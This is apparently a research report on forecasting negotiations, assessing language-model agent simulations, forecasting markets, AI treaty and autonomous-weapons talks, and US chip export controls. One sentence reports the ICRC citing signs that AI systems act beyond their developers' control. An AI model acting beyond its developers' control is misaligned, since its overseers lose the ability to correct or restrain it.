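The single prompt beat the separate agents by 0.07 to 0.12. It also did better at identifying which stakeholders a policy would affect. On that task, every version with separate agents did worse than a simple measure of how similar a policy's text was to each stakeholder's name and earlier policies.

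This result does not test Armstrong's idea that offers and reactions make role-play accurate, because the agents did not bargain over an outcome. Each answered a question about its own interests, and Le and colleagues think the single prompt did better because the model could compare all the stakeholders. The tasks therefore differed, although the result looks like the reverse of the human one, in which acting out the roles was much more accurate than imagining them.

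Letting the agents talk for longer did not consistently improve scores. On 20 policies, Qwen2.5-72B's score fell by 0.09 when agents chose whom to lobby and by 0.04 when they read everyone's current answers. Its score stayed level when agents debated those who disagreed with them, mainly because they changed only 4% of their answers. In a test of lobbying on 151 policies, DeepSeek-V3's score rose by about 0.015 over 20 rounds and Qwen2.5-72B's fell by 0.01.

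In those tests all the agents read the same text, whereas real delegations have private information. In a small pilot, each agent saw only the clause that applied to it. After exchanging reasons, the agents corrected three of 74 answers and made no new mistakes. Unlike the agents in the comparison test, they were also asked for reasons at the start, so private information may not explain the improvement.

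Past cases helped more than conversation. Adding 16 earlier examples, each labelled as a gain or a loss, raised macro-F1 by up to 0.07 in eight of nine settings (three models, each used in three ways). This fits the reasoning behind structured analogies, although here the researchers supplied the cases and the model made the final judgment. Richer descriptions of what each party wanted and feared helped less consistently, and they lowered the score of DeepSeek-V3's separate agents from 0.61 to 0.45. A detailed role description therefore may not produce a realistic negotiator.

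The evidence from PolicyCast has several limits. The three models are far behind those available in December 2026, and newer ones might play roles better. Most of the policies are domestic measures, and the records contain little about private negotiations. For the main comparison, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracted the reference answers from expert analyses, so the scores measure agreement with that model's reading of the analysts' views. The most important limit is that predicting who will gain or lose does not show where the parties will settle, though it might help an analyst estimate positions for a bargaining model.

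### Predicting whether bills pass

The PolicyCast task closest to forecasting how a negotiation will end covers 99 bills, of which 38 passed and 61 failed. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passed bills predicted correctly and the share of failed bills predicted correctly, so random guessing scores 0.50.

| Basis for the prediction | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
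| Jurisdiction only | 0.86 |
| Text of the bill | 0.80 |
| Text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Eight agents discuss the bill, then a model combines their views | 0.96 |

The jurisdiction rule considers only whether a bill is before the US Congress, where 14 of the 558 AI-related bills the researchers found became law. This crude base rate beat a language model that had read the bill. When the model was also given earlier events, it scored three points higher than the rule, but with 99 bills that lead amounts to two or three passed bills, or about four failed ones.

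The 0.96 may overstate how well discussion between agents works, because the models were trained after 64% of the bills and may have known many of the results. The records of which models and bills the researchers used are also incomplete, and Le and colleagues do not treat the passage scores as a fully controlled forecasting test.

### Agents take up the options named to them

Another PolicyCast experiment examined why agents act on each other's proposals. The researchers took 121 cases in which a DeepSeek-V3 agent had accepted a proposal, returned the agent to the same starting point, and changed one part of its prompt. The agent took the proposed action 5.8% of the time when the prompt contained no proposal, 35.5% when it contained the other agent's full argument, and 40.5% when it only listed the action as an available option.

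The five-point difference between the last two could be due to chance, but the arguments clearly added little or nothing to the effect of mentioning the option. The test used only one model and only proposals that agents had accepted before, so the percentages do not show how often proposals succeed in general.

The person who writes a simulation's instructions can partly determine its result. In simulations of the American chip export controls of October 2022, none of the 77 coalitions that agents formed linked American and Chinese parties, but 37 of 72 did when the instructions asked agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc. Neither result is strong evidence of whether the two countries would cooperate.

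Armstrong's precaution for human role-play is to have another writer prepare a second description. With language models, it would be easy and inexpensive to use 50 descriptions and see how much the results vary.

### Language models and human players

Several studies have given people and language models the same exercise. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Players could take 21 actions, from holding fire to cyberattacks. For 16 of these actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more advanced models were not closer to the experts.

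The discussions were less lifelike than the choices. One model wrote the dialogue for a whole team, and the players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the model that all the players were strict pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the team did. Such a simulation would therefore not help a forecaster predict how a change of minister would affect a negotiation.

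More recent models have not clearly solved these problems. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with students in four crisis simulations. Depending on the model, 25% to 54% of choices matched the students' in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched 17% to 33% of the time, and the models may have done no better than that in the second round.

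The design probably exaggerates the decline. The students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, while the models generated both rounds at once. The scenario with the highest agreement, a wildfire in the United States, also had no second round. The models generated every country's choices from a single prompt, so separate agents did not negotiate with each other. Matching the choices of one class of students is different from predicting what governments will do, and a second class might have chosen differently.

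The models most often justified their choices by stability and de-escalation, and seldom reasoned in openly adversarial terms. Agents that reason this way about a government whose officials think in terms of power or revenge may underestimate how willing it is to let talks fail. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (December 2025) also found large gaps between people's tactics and models' in the board game Diplomacy. The models were consistently worse at offering reassurance and sharing personal thoughts.

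Language models do better at predicting which way a change in the situation will shift people's decisions. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o agents to repeat three foreign-policy experiments that Joshua Kertzer and colleagues had run on 771 human groups. One experiment tested whether groups take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. Some simulated groups had a leader and others were groups of equals. In five of six comparisons, the change in the situation affected human and simulated groups in the same direction.

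With only six comparisons, at least five would agree about 11% of the time even if each were a coin toss. The one that did not agree came from the experiment most relevant to bargaining, which tested whether groups think less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary. Simulated groups with a leader moved in the opposite direction from the human ones, though the human effect was not statistically significant. Simulated members also disagreed with each other less than people did on two of the three tasks.

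Zhu and colleagues recommend using language-model simulations to decide which experiments to run on people. The evidence supports this modest use better than it supports forecasting. If adding a deadline makes simulated agents concede more, a researcher has a reason to study deadlines in people but still does not know the probability of a deal.

### Easy agreement or constant deadlock

Le and colleagues cite earlier research in which networks of agents drifted towards consensus, and some negotiation experiments show a similar readiness to agree. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents reached a deal in 96% of 160 two-party negotiations. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one of the five issues, yet 77% of the deals did not include it. Deals chosen at random from those acceptable to both sides would have left it out about as often.

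The agents identified the other side's top priority only 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also tended to assume that the other side wanted what they wanted. When the researchers showed the same transcript to models with different priorities, the models were right 67% of the time when they shared the priorities of the party they were judging and 52% when their priorities were opposed. These mistakes show that fluent conversation doesn't prove that the agents understand each other, but they don't by themselves make the agents unrealistic, because human negotiators also overlook shared interests.

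*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports better results from simulated nuclear crises, in which language models often predicted their opponents' moves accurately. But the models were sometimes badly wrong at the most important moments, and GPT-5.2 systematically underestimated aggression. The opponents were also language models, which may be easier for a model to predict than governments are.

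Agents do not always drift towards agreement. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five agents bargained over a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority would decide any open issues. Without private notes, 314 of 315 runs ended with no agreement. When each agent kept short private notes on concessions and open issues, 141 of 180 runs reached agreement. A forecast based on the share of runs that reached agreement would therefore have been 0.3% or 78%, depending on whether the agents kept notes.

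Neither figure looks realistic. Andric modelled the exercise on American regulatory negotiations, which reach full consensus in about a third of cases. Simple programs that followed textbook concession strategies reached agreement in most runs under the same rules, even though the authority's power to decide might make it sensible to hold out. Switching on the models' reasoning modes did not help. In one scenario, all 15 runs of DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning ended in deadlock, although the model softened its position in 93% of them and took a different path every time. Those concessions and varied paths could easily have led someone reading a few transcripts to think the simulation was working.

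Some researchers say their simulations are not meant for prediction. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), agents representing six countries bargain over tariffs and trade shares, and a simplified economic model calculates the effects. One version of the agents reached agreement 75% of the time but produced weaker economic results than agents that learned from earlier rounds. Kong and colleagues call the simulation's dynamics "synthetic and non-predictive" and use the simulation to compare agents rather than to forecast trade policy.

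### Outcomes learned in training

A model keeps what it learned in training even when researchers give it only documents from before a decision or tell it to play a role. An agent playing a minister might repeat the real minister's concession because the training data described it, and readers could not tell this from the transcript.

Choosing a model with an early training cutoff does not guarantee that the outcome was absent from its training data. Le and colleagues asked models six questions about events from 2023 onwards. GPT-3.5, whose stated cutoff was September 2021, used a term specific to the actual outcome in four answers, and in five when they repeated the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in all six. Some of those terms may have been guessable.

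Case descriptions can also reveal later events. The PolicyCast researchers removed phrases such as "signed into law" from the bills, but a filter like this misses indirect clues. The description for their simulation of the October 2022 chip controls mentioned an advanced Chinese chip from August 2023, and agents cited it in their arguments. The researchers call that simulation retrospective for this reason.

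Using newer models on old cases makes the problem worse, because their training data is more likely to include the results. Researchers who want to test today's models therefore need negotiations that have not yet ended.

### A test on unresolved negotiations

Few studies have tested AI on foreign policy. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records published between 2018 and April 2026 and found 12 that did. Five tested it directly and seven used substitutes such as the game Diplomacy. Pozniak and Sania worked mainly from titles and abstracts and could not see classified tests, so the true number is probably higher. They note that governments hide their preferences and that a single score can fail to reflect whether an agreement lasts. They recommend testing narrower tasks, such as mapping each party's interests, and comparing the results with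 how people already do the work.

Forecasting a negotiation's outcome is a narrow enough task to test if the question is precise. Researchers would choose negotiations that are still under way, define possible outcomes with dates for each, and fix the models, instructions and number of runs. They would also decide in advance how to turn results into probabilities, for example by counting 300 deals in 1,000 runs as a 30% chance. They would register the forecasts publicly before the talks end, and people who had not seen the forecasts would judge which outcomes occurred.

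Researchers should forecast the same cases using human role-players, a group of experts and a simple base rate. The most important comparison is with the same language model asked directly for a probability, which is how AI forecasting systems already work. If the direct answer is equally accurate, the simulation adds nothing to the forecast. Researchers should also register a separate forecast from each of several versions of the simulation, such as agents with and without notes, because averaging 0.3% and 78% would hide that the method had no stable answer.

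A handful of AI treaties would be too few to compare two forecasting methods. Suppose the methods' Brier scores differ by 0.05 on average, and the difference varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.2. Researchers would need about (2.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05)², or 125, negotiations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Most would have to be pay disputes, trade deals and bills that will be settled within about a year, with the few available AI negotiations reported separately.

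## Treaty and summit negotiations on AI

Since 2023, governments have concluded one treaty on AI and issued several summit declarations, and the United States and China have held a series of talks. Forecasters published too few checkable predictions about these negotiations to score any method, but the outcomes show what a forecaster would have had to get right. The UN talks on autonomous weapons are unfinished, so forecasters can try the methods on them now.

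### A treaty and a series of declarations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Two years later the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Canada and Japan, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (eucrim, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU ratified it in May 2026, but the list of parties in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows no date of entry into force for the EU.

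A forecast of "a binding AI treaty by the end of 2024" would have been right if a treaty only had to be open for signature by then, but wrong if it had to be in force. Anyone forecasting the treaty's effects also had to predict its exemptions. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the treaty to have limited effect because it exempts most private-sector activity.

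Summit declarations are easier to conclude because they are not binding, so the main uncertainty is who will sign. The British government started the series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* attributes the two refusals to very different reasons.

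Neither refusal was easy to predict from the country's past decisions. The United States had signed the Council of Europe's binding treaty five months earlier, under President Biden, and then rejected a non-binding text three weeks after President Trump took office. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had to predict both the election and the new president's policy. The British government had not changed since it signed the treaty, so someone who correctly expected Trump to refuse could still have been wrong about Britain.

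### Two accounts of the same talks

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text uses the term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", although the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one, so an exchange in October would have satisfied only the American text.

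The outcome of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November is less clear. The US and Chinese leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how human involvement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

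Suppose someone had forecast that "the United States and China will agree in 2026 to keep humans in charge of military AI". Bessent's interview is enough to count the forecast as correct if the question accepts one government's account, but not if it requires a joint text. The leaders at the summit also discussed tariffs, farm purchases and a trade truce that expires in January, and the United States had tightened its chip export controls just beforehand. One side might have made a concession on AI in exchange for something else, which a forecaster who looked only at AI would have missed.

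### The few forecasts made beforehand

Most of the published probabilities come from Metaculus. In December 2024 its users gave a 35% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development before 2030 (*Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*). By August 2025 the figure was 26%. In July 2025 users gave a 19% chance to a stricter outcome, that both countries would be parties to an AI regulation treaty by 2030 (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024). The forecast that the United States would sign a ban on autonomous weapons before 2031 fell from 11% in December 2024, when 46 people had answered the question, to 5% in October 2025 (*Will the United States sign a Treaty*, 2021).

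All of those questions are still open, and only three related forecasts with a known probability have been settled. Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty before 2025. They also gave 1% to a treaty between the two countries in Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty*, which was conditional on the United States banning TikTok or forcing its sale. Neither treaty came about. In Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm* (2021), they gave a 78% chance that the American policy review would reserve decisions on nuclear use for humans, and it did.

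The average Brier score for these three forecasts is (0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.0484) ÷ 3, or about 0.016. That is a very good score, but none of the questions tested whether forecasters can predict a negotiation. Two were almost certain to end in "no", and the third concerned a document that one government wrote alone.

Small markets provide even less evidence. Struct shows the trades in a market on whether the Trump administration would announce a US–China AI safety channel by 22 May 2026. Seven traders had exchanged $72 worth of contracts, and the price of "yes" fell from 62 cents to 38 cents within about two hours on a trade of 20 contracts. Traders on the play-money site Manifold gave a 56% chance of "yes" in *Will the AI Safety summit in France of 2025 weaken AI Safety*. The answer depended on a count of cancelled and new commitments or, if there were none, on the tone of the most-read news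 article, rather than on who signed.

In June 2025, the Manifold market *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force* gave a 66% chance that a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would be in force by the end of May 2027. That looks far too high, since the EU alone took 20 months to ratify the Council of Europe's finished treaty.

Insiders made predictions too. A State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that an attempt to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons was "likely to fail". That has been right so far, but the United States can block such rules itself, so the spokesperson was also stating American intentions. On 4 September 2026, Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that three diplomats doubted, because of American and Russian opposition, that the expert group on autonomous weapons would agree on a text that day. The group did agree,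 by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript.

No one seems to have run an expert survey like the one before the Paris climate conference ahead of any of these talks, or published a forecast from a bargaining model or role-play. We therefore can't tell which method would have predicted the outcomes best.

### What could happen to the autonomous weapons talks by 2028

The fullest account of November's decision is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The expert group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. In 2028 it is to report to the CCW states and recommend whether to adopt the text as a binding protocol. The group must agree on the report by consensus, so one state can block a recommendation before the wider membership considers it.

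A forecaster could divide the possible results by 31 December 2028 into four:

- **Binding protocol:** the CCW states adopt a text that binds those that consent to it, even if some parts are voluntary.
- **Non-binding text:** they adopt a text that creates no legal obligations.
- **Extension:** they adopt no text but agree to continue, perhaps with a mandate to negotiate a protocol.
- **Breakdown:** they adopt no text and give the group no further mandate.

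A group of states could also open treaty negotiations outside the CCW by the same date, whichever of the four results occurs.

### Four earlier arms negotiations

A forecaster could apply structured analogies to the talks by using the four cases below. The ratings are illustrative and were made for this report, not by a panel of experts.

| Past case | How it ended | Similarity (0–10) | Result it implies in the CCW | Treaty elsewhere? |
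|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions, 2011 | CCW states failed to agree on a protocol | 8 | Breakdown | Yes |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Three states blocked consensus, and the UN General Assembly then adopted the treaty by vote | 6 | Breakdown | Yes |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | CCW states adopted a binding protocol | 5 | Binding protocol | No |
| Biological weapons inspections, 2001 | The United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed | 4 | Breakdown | No |

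The cluster munitions talks get the highest rating because they took place in the same forum under the same consensus rule, and because many states wanted stronger rules than the major military powers did. But the United States supported the draft protocol in 2011, while about 50 states opposed it, mainly because it was weaker than the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which other governments had concluded outside the CCW in 2008. So supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons might also block a text in 2028 if they think it is too weak.

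Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013. The UN General Assembly adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, and it entered into force on 24 December 2014 (ATT Secretariat, *Final Report*, 2026). The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

The laser protocol is the encouraging case. It had 111 parties by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, and states agreed on it before any army had used the weapons. It also covered one narrow type of weapon, and the Pentagon had renounced blinding lasers a few weeks before the conference. Autonomous weapons are a much broader category, and armies were already starting to deploy them in 2021, according to Fortune. The biological weapons case gets a low rating because the dispute was largely about inspections. It does show how a new government can end a long negotiation. The Bush administration rejected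 the draft six months after taking office, when the talks had lasted more than six years.

The usual rule is to forecast the outcome of the most similar case, which here is a breakdown in the CCW and a treaty elsewhere. That forecast would change only if the laser case had a similarity rating above 8.

One reason to distrust this answer is that all four cases are attempts to write a binding treaty, so none could have produced the non-binding text that the United States wants. In July 2001 UN members, including the United States, agreed by consensus on a non-binding programme against the illegal trade in small arms. An expert who added that case and rated it 9 would forecast a non-binding text. Another reason is that the four cases show how talks ended but give little evidence about when. The CCW states renewed the cluster munitions talks every year from 2008 until they failed in 2011, so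 the correct forecast in 2008 for two years later was "extension".

A base rate depends just as much on which cases count. Since 1995, CCW states have adopted new or revised protocols on lasers, mines and, in 2003, clearing unexploded munitions. They failed to agree on anti-vehicle mines and cluster munitions. Three of the five attempts succeeded, but both attempts since 2003 failed. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises the Guardian as saying that the CCW has produced no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years, which leaves out the 2003 protocol.

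### Coding positions under a consensus rule

An analyst using a bargaining model could score positions on a scale where 0 means no new text, 40 a non-binding text, 70 a binding protocol that restates existing law, and 100 a protocol with new prohibitions. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Party | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 100 | 70 | 7,000 |
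| Russia | 0 | 70 | 80 | 5,600 |
| China | 60 | 90 | 50 | 4,500 |
| Seven states leading the push for a treaty | 100 | 30 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Other supporters of a treaty | 90 | 60 | 50 | 3,000 |
| US partners (such as Japan and South Korea) | 50 | 60 | 50 | 3,000 |

The American position is the easiest to code. In a paper of 4 November, the United States called for a non-binding text. It had proposed a voluntary code of conduct in 2021, under a different president, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). Russia argues that existing law is enough, according to Jurist. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked for a protocol within a year.

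China is much harder to place. It abstained in October when a UN committee voted 163 to 5 to urge the CCW states to move on to negotiations, and an abstention is compatible with almost any position on the scale. The other treaty supporters are hard to count. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted 66 CCW members ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. In November it counted 98 states, using a looser test.

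The weighted average is 1,270,000 ÷ 26,100, or about 49, which is closest to a non-binding text. Moving China from 60 to 100 raises the average to about 56, which is slightly closer to a binding protocol, so a guess about one government could reverse the forecast.

A more serious problem is that the average ignores the veto. If the United States and Russia would accept nothing above 40, and some treaty supporters would accept nothing below 70, no text could win consensus, but the model would still predict 49. An analyst would need to estimate what each state would accept rather than let the talks fail, and governments have good reason to hide that. Even Russia's official position is a poor guide, since it was near 0 but Russia let the November mandate through.

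The proposals for that mandate, which 日本時事新聞 compares, show how states can agree without settling the main dispute.

| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Another proposal at the conference | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
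| **Decision** | Text of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States got the number of days it wanted, and treaty supporters got a deadline closer to their proposal than to the American one. Averaging the American and seven-state proposals would have predicted 17 or 18 days. A model in which negotiators trade concessions on different issues, such as the Exchange Model, could have produced this outcome. That is weak evidence for the model, because someone who already knows the result can explain almost any compromise as a trade.

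### Reducing 128 states to six roles

An organiser could run a role-play with the six parties in the table and a chair who drafts texts but cannot block them. Each player would get a short account of one party's aims and the November mandate. The session would represent the four weeks of meetings in 2027 and 2028, and the chair could declare agreement only if none of the six players objected.

Six players make consensus look much easier than it is. If each of 128 states had an independent 1% chance of blocking a text, the text would have about a 28% chance of surviving (0.99^128). With six states, it would have about a 94% chance. Real states do not decide independently, and most would hesitate to block a text alone, but merging them into blocs still removes possible vetoes. An organiser could add a seventh player that represents a different state in each session, such as India in one and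 Israel in another.

Role-play can also miss disputes over procedure. At the November conference, states failed to adopt even an agenda or rules of procedure. The CCW's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will. Students given a draft text and an hour to discuss it would skip the stage at which real delegates can get stuck. The organiser could let any player spend part of the session on procedural objections, and require delegates to get approval from a separate "ministry" player before giving up a stated position. Nobody has tested whether these additions make role-play more accurate.

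### Walkouts, elections and new technology

Treaty supporters can leave the CCW, as supporters of the cluster munitions ban did. The October vote suggests that they could win a majority in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. But states that voted to urge negotiations in one forum may not join a treaty written in another. The threat to leave might also change the CCW talks, because the United States and Russia may prefer a modest CCW text to a stronger treaty they can't block. Role-players can discover this if the rules let them walk out. A bargaining model can represent it only if the analyst estimates what each side expects to gain elsewhere. Whether market and tournament forecasts cover a move to another forum depends on how the question is worded. A question posted on usa2028.pages.dev (2026) would count a treaty adopted before 2029 by the General Assembly, the CCW or a similar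 body, so it could resolve "yes" even if the CCW talks failed.

Changes of government probably matter less before the 2028 deadline than they did in Paris. The next American president takes office in January 2029, and American opposition to binding rules has already lasted through one change of president. Changes of government matter more for longer forecasts, such as the Metaculus question that runs to 2031. Structured analogies can suggest that elections sometimes end talks, but forecasters can't use them to predict who will win.

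Advances in AI could move governments toward or away from a binding treaty. The United States argued in its November paper that a non-binding text would be easier to update as technology changes. The ICRC cited signs that AI can act beyond its developers' control as a reason to conclude a treaty quickly. The expert group's working definition excludes weapons when the person planning an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. As armies hand more of those choices to software, the same definition will cover more weapons, and military powers will give up more by accepting it. Positions and salience coded in 2026, like role descriptions written that year, may therefore be out of date by 2028.

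On this evidence, a binding CCW protocol by the end of 2028 is unlikely, because the United States and Russia would have to drop or suspend their opposition within two years. It is harder to predict whether the talks will produce a non-binding text or an extension. States reached consensus in both September and November 2026 by leaving the legal question open, which makes a complete breakdown less likely than the analogies suggest. Experts could record probabilities for all four results before the group first meets on 1 March 2027, and revise them after its second session ends on 3 September and after the CCW states meet on 10–12 November.

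## Export controls and technical standards for AI

The United States can stop its companies selling chips to China without any other country's consent, whereas a single state can block a text in the CCW. Forecasting export controls therefore means predicting what a few officials will do, and they often act with little warning. Standards committees involve hundreds of experts and usually complete the standards they start, so the timing and content of a standard are harder to predict than whether it will be completed.

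### A government, its allies and its target

A government first decides what its own companies may sell. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule on AI chip exports worldwide. It let 18 close partners buy almost freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept China and Russia largely shut out. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

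The forecast that the United States would issue a worldwide chip rule was correct, but the rule never took practical effect. In January a forecaster knew that a new president was about to take office, that new presidents usually review their predecessor's last-minute rules, and that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposed this one. But many Republicans had supported strict controls on China, so a probability near 50% that the rule would be withdrawn would have been reasonable.

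Whether allies will join American export controls is a separate question. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but China could still buy similar machines from ASML in the Netherlands and from Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan. The Dutch trade minister said in November that her country would not simply copy the American measures. In January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished understanding. The Netherlands announced controls on 8 March that took effect on 1 September, and Japan announced controls on 31 March that took effect on 23 July. Neither set of controls named China.

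A forecast in November 2022 that Japan and the Netherlands would "join the American controls within six months" would have been right only if announcing controls counted as joining. The controls were not in force by then, and the Dutch ones did not match the American ones because they left out some older ASML machines. The United States restricted those machines itself in October 2023, and the Dutch government took over the licensing a year later.

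Experts using structured analogies would have found precedents both for allies going along with American restrictions and for allies resisting them. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had withheld a licence to export ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019. But in 1982 European governments told their companies to ignore American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline, and President Reagan lifted the sanctions within months. Role-play would also have been practical, since the negotiations involved three governments and a few companies, not many more parties than the conflicts Green and Armstrong studied.

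The third problem is that the target country can bargain, by offering something in return for looser controls or by retaliating. The clearest example is Nvidia's H20 chip.

### How the H20 ban ended after three months

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to be sold in China within American export limits. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted sales in April 2025 and let them resume three months later. Days before the halt, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need for magnets. The two governments held trade talks in Geneva in May and in London in June.

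| Party | What it wanted | What outsiders knew before July |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | A trade deal and a steady supply of rare earths | He wanted a deal, but it was unclear what he would give up for it |
| Officials and members of Congress concerned with security | To keep advanced chips away from China's military | They had defended the controls in public |
| Nvidia | Access to a market that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued at $50 billion | Huang had called the controls a failure |
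| Chinese government | Looser American controls, and room for its own chipmakers to grow | It had demanded looser controls, but how it weighed the two aims was secret |

Trump appears to have made the final decision. Huang met him on 10 July, and on 14 July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Senior officials then linked the decision to the rare-earths deal, although in June Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had denied that the United States was trading chip controls for rare earths. A forecaster who relied on official statements would have been misled, whether Bessent was concealing the exchange or the negotiators had not yet agreed on it.

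It is unclear whether anyone published a probability for this decision beforehand. Nvidia had as much reason as anyone to predict it correctly, and in June Huang said the company's forecasts would exclude China. His statement is weak evidence of what he expected, because companies prefer to promise too little rather than too much.

Nvidia's shares rose by 4% on 15 July, which suggests that the decision surprised many investors. If they thought that renewed sales were worth 5% of the company's value, they must have given them a 20% chance beforehand, since (1 − 0.2) × 5% = 4%. If they thought the sales were worth 8%, the chance was 50%. The calculation assumes that no other news moved the price and that investors now considered the sales certain.

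Structured analogies might have given the earliest warning. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Trump intervened after speaking to Xi, and the ban ended in July in return for a fine of $1 billion. In 2025 the president and the department were the same, and the interval was again three months. The case of Huawei, another Chinese telecoms company, ended differently. Trump promised in 2019 to relax the controls on it, but his administration tightened them in 2020. An expert could have listed both cases in May 2025, but ZTE is much easier to identify as the better match now that the outcome is known.

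A bargaining model limited to chips would probably have failed to predict the reversal. The Exchange Model could have predicted it, but only if the analyst had included rare earths as a second issue and disregarded the officials who denied that the two were linked. Role-players could have arrived at the exchange if their instructions had covered both issues and let the president overrule his advisers. The White House scenarios of 2022 did not allow for such a result.

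Tournament forecasters who followed the news would have had a late but useful warning. At the start of July the United States lifted another restriction from the same dispute, on chip-design software, and Huang met Trump a week later. Forecasters using any of these methods would have found the terms hard to predict. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the chip in China, which few people would have listed as a possible outcome.

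### Approved, shipped or still for sale

Nvidia sold few H20 chips after it received permission, because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them. In December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the more powerful H200.

The Commerce Department then approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia made almost 580,000 of them, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). A House of Representatives committee released the records in November and highlighted four of the Chinese companies involved, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips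 Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026).

The records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", but Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China in its latest quarter. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that by 18 November the company had stopped shipping them, although it still had American approval, and had left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast.

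The answer to "will Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in 2026?" is yes if licences or deliveries count, but no if the company must still be shipping at the end of November. A forecaster who correctly predicted American policy could still have been wrong about the trade, because a sale requires a willing seller, a willing buyer and the Chinese government's consent as well as an American licence. If each of these four conditions has an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones are met, the chance of a sale is 0.8^4, or about 41%.

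Such forecasts also take time to score. Libnanews' *Nvidia et la Chine* (2026) notes that the record of licences stops in May, so the public learned about those approvals at least six months late. The table shows which information is available to forecasters.

| Forecasting problem | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| A government's own decision | Published rules, speeches, company filings, election dates | The leader's priorities, private lobbying, most licence decisions |
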